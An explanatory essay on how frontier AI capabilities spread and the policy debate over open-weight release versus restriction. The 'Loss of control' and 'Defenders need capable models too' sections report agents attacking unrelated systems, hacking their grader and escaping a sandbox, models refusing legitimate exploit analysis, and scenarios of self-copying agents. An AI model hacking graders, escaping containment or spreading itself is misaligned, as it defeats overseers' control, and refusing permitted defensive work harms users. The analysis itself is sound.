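# How Advanced AI Capabilities Spread, and What Their Spread Means for Risk

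## How a capable model reaches new hands

AI capabilities spread when people other than a model's developer gain the ability to do what the model does. This can happen when a company opens its service to paying customers, or when a stranger posts a leaked model file on the internet. The spread affects risk because a skill such as finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and because only some ways of spreading let the developer turn a user away. Most of the argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, and how long their abilities stay limited to a few people.

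### What a model consists of

A language model is a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called its *weights* (or parameters). The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model. *Training* sets the weights. The program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. For a large model, this is repeated over trillions of tokens.

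The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical training sequence. The largest model has about 375 billion weights. Its makers first trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. The first stage used most of the computation. Next, the model worked on tasks in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A program scored each result, and further training reinforced the behavior that had led to success. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes and fit on a consumer hard drive.

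*Fine-tuning* is additional training on a finished model, usually much shorter than the original training. It can teach the model a company's house style or a medical specialty, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Inference* is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it.

Researchers measure *training compute* in FLOP, a count of the additions and multiplications that chips perform. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training, and two per weight for each token the finished model reads or writes. The largest K2-Horizon model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights on any one token. By this rule, its first training stage took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running it takes about 47 billion operations per token. It would have to process about 45 trillion tokens to use as much computation as that first stage.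 Training therefore takes far more computation than each later use, although a large model still needs expensive chips to run at all.

Developers differ in how much of this they share. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a hosted service. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. *Open source* is a stricter term, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate and study the model. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which overstates how much most developers publish. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the description of the training data that the definition requires. K2-Horizon, published a few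 months later, includes its data, code and intermediate versions, which is still unusual.

### Use, modification and building

Three different abilities can spread. *Use* means getting answers or actions out of a model, and an account with a hosted service is enough. *Modification* means changing how the model behaves, which requires the model's weights or a developer willing to fine-tune it for a customer. *Building* means training a similarly capable model from scratch, which requires data, code, experienced engineers and a large number of chips.

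Publishing a model's weights lets others use and modify it, but leaves their ability to build one roughly unchanged. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can't reproduce a model without its training code and data. Even when a fully open release includes both, users still have to find the chips to train the model.

What happens next depends a good deal on which power has spread. A group that holds a copy of a 2026 model can keep it for good and improve it slightly, but the group will fall behind as newer models improve. A group that has learned to build models can produce a better one the following year. But for someone who wants to commit a single crime, it is enough to modify an existing model to remove its refusals.

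### Five routes

Most people use capable models through a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests through a chat page or an API (an interface for other programs). Customers can use the model, but can modify it only in ways the developer chooses to sell. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can monitor and block requests, ban users, fix weak spots and withdraw the model. These measures, together with training the model to refuse harmful requests, are the developer's *safeguards*. Customers also become somewhat dependent on the developer, which can change or retire a model they have built a business on.

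Another developer can also train a comparable model independently, and more developers can afford to as costs fall. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 he could train a slightly better model for about $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and the same rate may not hold at the frontier. The *access effect* is the fall over time in the investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A fixed investment also buys more performance each year, which is called the *performance effect*, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others catch up with where they used to be. The original developer cannot withdraw or monitor a model that somebody else has trained, and may never learn that it exists.

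Open release is quicker. Once the developer publishes the weights, everyone with suitable hardware can immediately run and modify the model without sending their data to anyone, and can count on a version that no supplier can change. The developer permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban users, and AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often undo refusal training easily. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly banned this. The developer also cannot see where its model has gone. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that no central source of data captures how open models spread, so researchers rely on proxies such as download counts and the number of modified versions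 on public sites.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that some of the stronger model's ability carries over. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) would also apply the term to using a stronger model only to judge a weaker one's answers. Distillation is common inside companies, and the K2 Team used a form of it to finish its smallest model. It causes unwanted spread when a rival collects the outputs through a hosted service. The stronger model's developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but it cannot control the new model afterwards. Anthropic has traced such campaigns to Chinese laboratories, though scaling01 concedes that nobody knows how much they contributed.

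The last route is theft of the model's weights by an intruder or an insider. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the thief can use and modify it without paying to train it. The developer may detect the theft, but it can't switch off the copy or monitor its use. How far the model then spreads depends largely on the thief's motives. A government that steals a model for its own purposes has strong reason to keep it secret, so the model may spread no further, whereas a thief who posts the weights online makes them available to anyone, as an open release would.

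### Four releases that shaped the debate

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern that people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released a much smaller version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It called this a staged release, meant to give people time to study each version before the next appeared. OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce the work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had. None had yet published a full-size model, and some had deliberately adopted staged release themselves, so the delay depended partly on other groups choosing to hold back.

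Outside partners ran experiments on GPT-2 during the delay. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, a difference small enough to make OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. It's hard to conclude much from this about whether staged release works, because nine months without strong evidence of misuse could also mean that the model was too weak to do much damage.

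In February 2023 Meta tried a narrower form of sharing, offering LLaMA, a set of four models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week a user of the message board 4chan had posted a link to the files, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, and at least one repository on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, but the torrents remained available. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but within reach of every malicious actor who looked for it.

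The leak brought politicians into a specialist debate about open models. Advocates of openness thought it would push developers to build safeguards, according to Fortune (2023), and Meta said it would not give up its open research. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley granted that open models let more people find and fix flaws and could keep a few companies from dominating the field. They objected that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and that no one could update or control the model once it was out. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took offline. Taking it offline did not affect the copies of LLaMA already in circulation. By July Meta had chosen to release the weights of a successor, Llama 2.

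In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Its apparent efficiency, including a low reported training cost, startled investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything. Meinhardt and colleagues think users took to DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough, rather than because they were the best at every task. If they are right, performance rankings alone can't explain how models spread.

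Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced on 16 July 2026, was the largest open-weight release up to that point. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly two thousand times as many as GPT-2. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that the model trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For its first eleven days K3 was available only as a hosted service. Outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights.

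Moonshot published K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte file, on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) described the licence as a modified MIT licence, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), which quotes the terms, reports that Moonshot had dropped that name and now required larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. Seven providers were already offering K3 through a single marketplace on the day the weights were released. Few individuals own the hardware to run a model this large, so most people can use even an open-weight K3 only as a hosted service, but they have several hosts to choose from and no single company can withdraw it. By early December Moonshot had a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appears in a comparison of open and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

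The *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. For a dangerous capability, the lag can give defenders *preparation time*, when they know what is coming and can repair their systems before everyone has it. People who accept this history still disagree about what to do. Some think governments and developers should restrict the spread of the most capable models, since nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. Others think they should welcome open release and wide access, because these let more people examine, adapt and benefit from the technology and prevent a few companies or states from controlling it. A third group thinks restriction can delay the spread but can't stop it, so societies should put their main effort into being ready when dangerous capabilities become common.

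## The case for restricting the spread of the most capable models

Most people who want to restrict AI models would restrict only some of them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open release had so far done more good than harm. They object to publishing the weights of some highly capable models, such as one that could help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Such a model might become safe to publish once societies can cope with it better. Until then, Seger and colleagues would give outside researchers and auditors supervised access.

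In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the spread of the most capable models as a nonproliferation problem, like the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They want states to track high-end AI chips and stop chip smuggling, and developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models secret. AI companies would detect and refuse malicious users, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. These measures are aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states. Between great powers, they rely on deterrence.

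In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asks for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could profit from rules that slow its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's earlier call for mandatory tests would bring accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, though academic researchers had already made most of the same arguments.

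### A release cannot be undone

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw a published one, so waiting keeps both options open while nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. Seger and colleagues add that developers have often discovered what a model could do only after deploying it. Users also fine-tune published models and connect them to new tools, so tests before release can't cover everything a model may later be able to do.

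Safety updates don't solve the problem once a dangerous model has spread. A security update for a web browser usually leaves the user with a better browser, but a safety update to an AI model often removes something the model used to do, and the people who most want the dangerous ability have the most reason to keep the old version. Releasing one model can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

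Irreversibility matters only if the model is dangerous enough, and waiting deprives people of a useful tool. Waiting also protects very little once somebody else has published an equally capable model. The argument is therefore strongest for the first release of a new dangerous capability and much weaker for later releases of the same capability.

### More holders, more chances of disaster

The best-known general argument about dangerous abilities becoming common comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and gray ones (mixed or moderately harmful), but no black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

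Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but somebody would leak or rediscover the method. They could also confiscate glass, but they would never find all of it. Many cities would soon be destroyed, although almost nobody wanted that.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its policing and global governance. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The danger comes partly from the variety of human motives, because a small fraction of people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would cause mass destruction even at high cost to themselves.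 He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

The more people or groups hold a model, the more likely it is that at least one of them will cause a disaster with it. Suppose that *n* holders each independently have a probability *p* of causing one. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% with ten holders, 9.5% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand. Extra years have the same effect as extra holders. If each holder's risk is 0.1% per year, a hundred holders also reach about 63% after ten years, and the risk keeps accumulating because nobody can recall the weights.

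Nobody has measured *p*, so the 63% is only an illustration. It also depends on the holders being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster for every holder. The chance of any disaster is then only 0.1%, but if the flaw exists, a thousand disasters would happen together. Seger and colleagues think shared flaws are a real danger because the flaws carry over into whatever people build on a model, and users often fail to install fixes.

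Uncertainty about the technology also makes the holders' risks less independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model can't cause a disaster at all, and a 10% chance that each holder's risk is 1%. The average risk per holder is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among a thousand holders is now about 10%. I suspect this explains many disagreements about open models, because a person who thinks a given model is probably harmless can accept the formula and still calculate a low probability of disaster.

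The holders also differ in means and motives, but this need not lower the figure much. If 990 of the thousand holders are harmless and the other ten each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the average is again 0.1% and the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. Who the holders are matters more than how many there are. One competent terrorist group adds far more risk than a thousand hospitals, which add almost none. The provider of a hosted model can at least try to tell such users apart, which isn't possible when anyone can download the model.

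However, screening has to be very thorough. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people willing to cause a catastrophe, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to cause one. Lack of skill or money may keep some of them from using a model, but Seger and colleagues expect that barrier to weaken. They estimate that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while renting chips to run it costs $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few answers from a model if one of them reveals a critical flaw.

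The formula also leaves out defense. If defenders stop nine attempts in ten, *p* falls to 0.01% and the 63% probability falls to 9.5%. Wide access could help them do this, since defenders get the model too. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favor defenders spread freely, but they think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. The Chrome browser gets frequent updates, but the software that runs a water plant may go unpatched for years because the plant can't stop or the supplier has gone out of business. Anthropic similarly argues that a capable model might help somebody weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Seger and colleagues also expect open release of highly capable models to favor attackers, but call that conclusion tentative. Evidence of actual misuse matters more here than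 the formula.

Bostrom's argument, if accepted, also supports far more than keeping some weights private. He considers censorship a stopgap. His general remedy for easily available weapons of mass destruction is policing that can intercept nearly anyone preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which would cost less than 1% of world output at about $140 per person a year. Bostrom says little about the dangers of such a system and regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. People who want to restrict AI models but don't want universal surveillance have to argue that a delay is worth having for its own sake.

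### The least careful developer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is a fair criticism of treating *p* as a constant. But a careful company can lower the risk only from its own models, unless others copy its methods.

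The same formula applies to developers. Suppose ten companies can each build a certain dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of deciding not to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Even if they all try to estimate the danger honestly, the company with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. Özcan and colleagues criticize current practice because it lets one company publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

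*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have run such tests privately, but outsiders had no way to know. OpenAI's standard of comparing a new model with existing ones also gets looser over time, because every release by a less careful company raises the level of danger that the next company can call normal.

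Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, pressing its rivals to match it. That may work among companies that recruit from the same pool of people, but it seems less likely to influence a foreign developer with different customers and government backing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The argument therefore supports common rules much better than it supports voluntary restraint, and Anthropic concedes that mandatory testing would have to include China to be effective. Without such rules, a careful developer's restraint only delays the spread of a capability until another developer publishes it.

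### Loss of control

A model can also cause harm that its operators did not intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them. The damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

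He uses the incident to argue for slower development, not against open release. But wide release would make such an event harder to contain. A company that runs its agents on its own machines can monitor them and shut them down, at least until they copy themselves elsewhere. Once the weights are public, thousands of people can run the same agents, some without monitoring. An agent trying to spread wouldn't have to steal its own weights, because it could download them.

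Somebody might also release an uncontrolled agent on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an early agent whose user told it to cause harm, though it achieved nothing. They fear that a much stronger system told to "survive and spread" could copy itself into scattered data centers and pay for them with stolen cryptocurrency, which North Korea already uses to fund some of its projects. One such person would be enough, so the many-holders calculation applies here too.

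A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that even if Anthropic succeeds in controlling Claude, that won't control an open model that somebody else runs without precautions. The essay values open models and doesn't favor regulating them yet, but sees no plan for this problem. It quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who expects that by the time open models become this dangerous, governments and companies will have far stronger closed ones, which could find and stop a terrorist group or limit the damage. The essay objects that this would require surveillance of AI users almost everywhere, which no single country could impose, and that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

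Kokotajlo's reply gets stronger if progress speeds up, since a six-month lag would then mean a larger gap in ability. Faster progress also makes the other ways of losing control more pressing. Hendrycks and colleagues think control would probably fail if a developer let AI systems do AI research at full speed without human direction. This could happen inside a single closed company, so restricting the spread of weights would do little to prevent it.

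### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Advocates of restriction often point out that nuclear weapons have stayed rare. Only nine states have them, and experts don't believe that any terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the luck that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Secrecy did much less, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did and would have needed only another year or two without its spies.

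Hendrycks and colleagues think states can control advanced chips much as they control uranium. Chips are physical objects, and production of the best ones is concentrated in Taiwan, so states can count them and track shipments. The United States and China also share an interest in keeping them from terrorists, despite their rivalry. The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, which takes many chips.

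The comparison with nuclear weapons works badly once the model exists. Enriching uranium for a second bomb is about as hard as for the first, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. A published model is closer to Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear bomb made of glass and a battery, at least for anyone who can rent the hardware. Civilian use of AI is also harder to separate from harmful use. Power reactors mostly run on uranium that is much less enriched than a bomb requires, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same AI model may be used to repair one bank's software and to attack another bank.

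Advocates reply that chip control is only one of their measures. They also propose secure storage, to keep the weights from being copied, and tests for dangerous capabilities, to separate the few models that need restriction from the many that don't. Existing controls show how difficult such measures are in practice. But Bostrom argues that a delay can help even if every dangerous technology eventually arrives, provided that people use the time to develop protection first. How much it helps depends on the threat. Six months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but it is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

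## The case for open release and wide access

People who favor open release usually admit that it carries risks, but they argue that restriction does too. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the most capable models, those companies and the governments that regulate them decide who can use the models and on what terms, and everyone else has to trust what the companies report about safety. Few supporters want closed models to disappear. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for example, wrote in July 2026 that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier, according to PPC Land.

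### From a government report to an industry letter

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied the question on President Biden's orders and gathered 332 public comments. Its report that July, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the government to monitor open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. NTIA saw too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

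NTIA's *Recommendations* also called for the government to track each risk against thresholds and consider restrictions once the marginal risks (the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do without them) substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA also wanted to measure the lag between closed and open models, because that lag is how much time the government would have to respond. It acknowledged that evidence of a danger might come only after somebody had built or released a model that posed it. Testing closed models would give some warning, since open models will probably be able to do the same things later. But NTIA's advice to wait for evidence depended on monitoring that, by its own account, the government couldn't yet do for many of these risks.

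The question came up again in July 2026, this time about Chinese models. According to PPC Land, Trump administration officials had repeatedly considered limiting American access to them, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked each plan. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers.

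On 24 July, 25 companies and groups answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon signed later, and the list grew to about 270 names. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

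The letter's signers ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that nobody can take weights back after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They defend distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed ones. The Center for European Policy Analysis read this passage as rejecting the charge that Moonshot had copied American models, but the letter mentions neither Moonshot nor China. The signers also don't explain how to tell lawful distillation from unlawful, which may be why Anthropic could endorse the same remedy while calling for a crackdown on Chinese distillation.

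Many signers have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Anthropic does on the other side. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and cloud companies rent those chips out. The letter also doesn't commit its signers to anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed.

### What researchers and users gain

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and compared them with more than 130 that used closed models. It identified eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model to make it cheaper to run and training it further to expand its general knowledge. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly require the weights. The eighth, prompting (giving the model inputs and studying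 its outputs), works equally well on a closed model, and the researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else.

CSET's count shows which kinds of research need weights, but not how much research would stop without the newest ones, since many experiments work just as well on an older or smaller model. People who want restrictions would offer researchers supervised access, but then the developer usually decides who may study its model and which experiments to allow. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* also argues that scientists can't draw reliable conclusions from a model when they know too little about how its developer built and deployed it. Open weights only partly solve that problem, because most developers still don't release their training data.

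Users can keep their data private by running an open model on their own machines. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to send patient records to another company. Local models also work without an internet connection and avoid the delay of sending data to a distant server. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) considers that delay unacceptable for a self-driving car or a rescue drone. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model themselves when its developer has no commercial reason to do it for them. These advantages are greatest for small models, since most people can use a model as large as K3 only through a host.

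Open models make users less dependent on a supplier. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about cyber risk, and both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A company that had downloaded an open model could have kept working. *Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street, calls this power a kill switch and argues that it pushes foreign users toward Chinese models. Someone worried about dangerous models might draw the opposite lesson, since the government could withdraw these two only because they were closed.

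Competition should also lower prices. Once several companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than the model costs to run. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models that handles about 1% of world spending on inference. Open models routinely reached at least 90% of closed models' performance and cost much less, yet closed models had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue, as ITPro reports. By those figures, closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use. Cheaper open models did not by themselves lower most customers' bills, perhaps because customers needed the last few percent of performance or found switching troublesome.

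Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing models that could help somebody cause a disaster. A clinic, for example, can summarize its records with a model that has little information about weapons. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but they omit that the report applies this judgment only to models "not capable enough to be dangerous". They do accept that the general benefits can't settle whether to publish any particular frontier model. To justify publishing a dangerous one, supporters need arguments that apply to dangerous capabilities themselves, and they have two, one about defense and one about power.

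### Defenders need capable models too

The letter's signers argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an exploit from launching one. According to Brookings, Hugging Face then worked out how the intrusion had happened with help from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

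A closed developer could fix this problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals. Open weights let defenders act in an emergency without the developer's approval, but they give attackers the same freedom. R Street, even though it supports open release, notes that hackers on Russian-language platforms soon discussed how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls.

R Street also doubts that limiting access to a model keeps its abilities from spreading. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos, a model that had found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, to give defenders a head start. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved comparable results on the same code by running several older open models in parallel. Their test was easier than the one Mythos had faced, because the firms knew the code contained serious flaws. The results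 still suggest that the head start was shorter than the gap between the individual models would imply.

Anthropic accepts much of the letter but disputes this part, again pointing out how slowly people could defend themselves against a weaponized virus. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about pathogens because it comes from computer security, where a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw the same day.

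### Who can build the next model

A frontier model is expensive to train and cheap to copy, and a few large companies tend to dominate markets for such goods. According to NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the 2024 report, Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. Brookings warns that if a few closed providers dominate, they may also influence regulation in ways that keep new competitors out. Restricting only the few most capable models doesn't address this concern, since those models also give their owners the most power.

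Publishing a model's weights breaks the developer's monopoly on that model, so the developer can no longer cut off access for a start-up that becomes a rival. For this reason, NTIA expected open weights to make the market for AI applications more competitive.

But NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the frontier industry, because newcomers would still lack the chips. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) argues that talk of openness often distracts from how concentrated AI development is. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a company that publishes only weights "has redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". Open release can even strengthen a large company, if others adopt its standards and improve its tools for free.

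The available figures mostly support the objection. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a count of 59 significant new models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. The United States also has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. By then, anyone had been able to download capable weights for more than two years. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of developers releasing open models has grown faster than the number of closed developers since 2023. This is some evidence of wider participation, but many of the open developers work far from the frontier.

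Supporters can reply that open release protects most people from model builders even if they never build a model themselves, because they can switch if a supplier raises its prices, censors its model or shuts them out. Adapting a model from published weights is also much cheaper than training one from scratch, so a university or a small country can at least produce a model that suits its own needs.

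This reply is convincing for today's models, but the protection weakens as they age. A downloaded model gives its user bargaining power only while it remains good enough to switch to, and faster progress shortens that time. The concentration argument therefore depends on several independent developers continuing to publish strong models. The letter's requests for computing and shared datasets matter here because granting them would help more organizations train their own models. Open release also doesn't stop a developer from keeping a stronger model to itself. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will secretly train such a model for its army and security services, which it could do whether or not other models are open.

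### Openness and national advantage

The letter argues both that open weights may be good for the people who use them, wherever the weights come from, and that American open weights may be good for the United States. These arguments can lead to different conclusions. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, make only the first. They value outside scrutiny, privacy, local languages and a wider distribution of power, and a researcher in any country can get these from a Chinese or American model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

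Hedlin is more concerned with American leadership, which he thinks would also make open models safer. He grants that release is irreversible and that safeguards are often easy to remove, but he expects American researchers to be better placed to develop safeguards that survive release. He wants them to share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to pay developers that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Under his plan, the government would also favor such models in some of its purchases, and closed developers would sell the right to distill their models. The safety part of the plan depends on durable safeguards that researchers have yet to develop.

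The two arguments would conflict over a US ban on Chinese models, which might help American companies but would leave American users and researchers with fewer open models. Brookings thinks a ban would fail even as industrial policy, and compares it to the tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for American buyers while Chinese manufacturers gained ground elsewhere. American open releases create the opposite conflict. They widen access but also give Chinese developers models to build on, which NTIA listed among the possible reasons for restricting weights.

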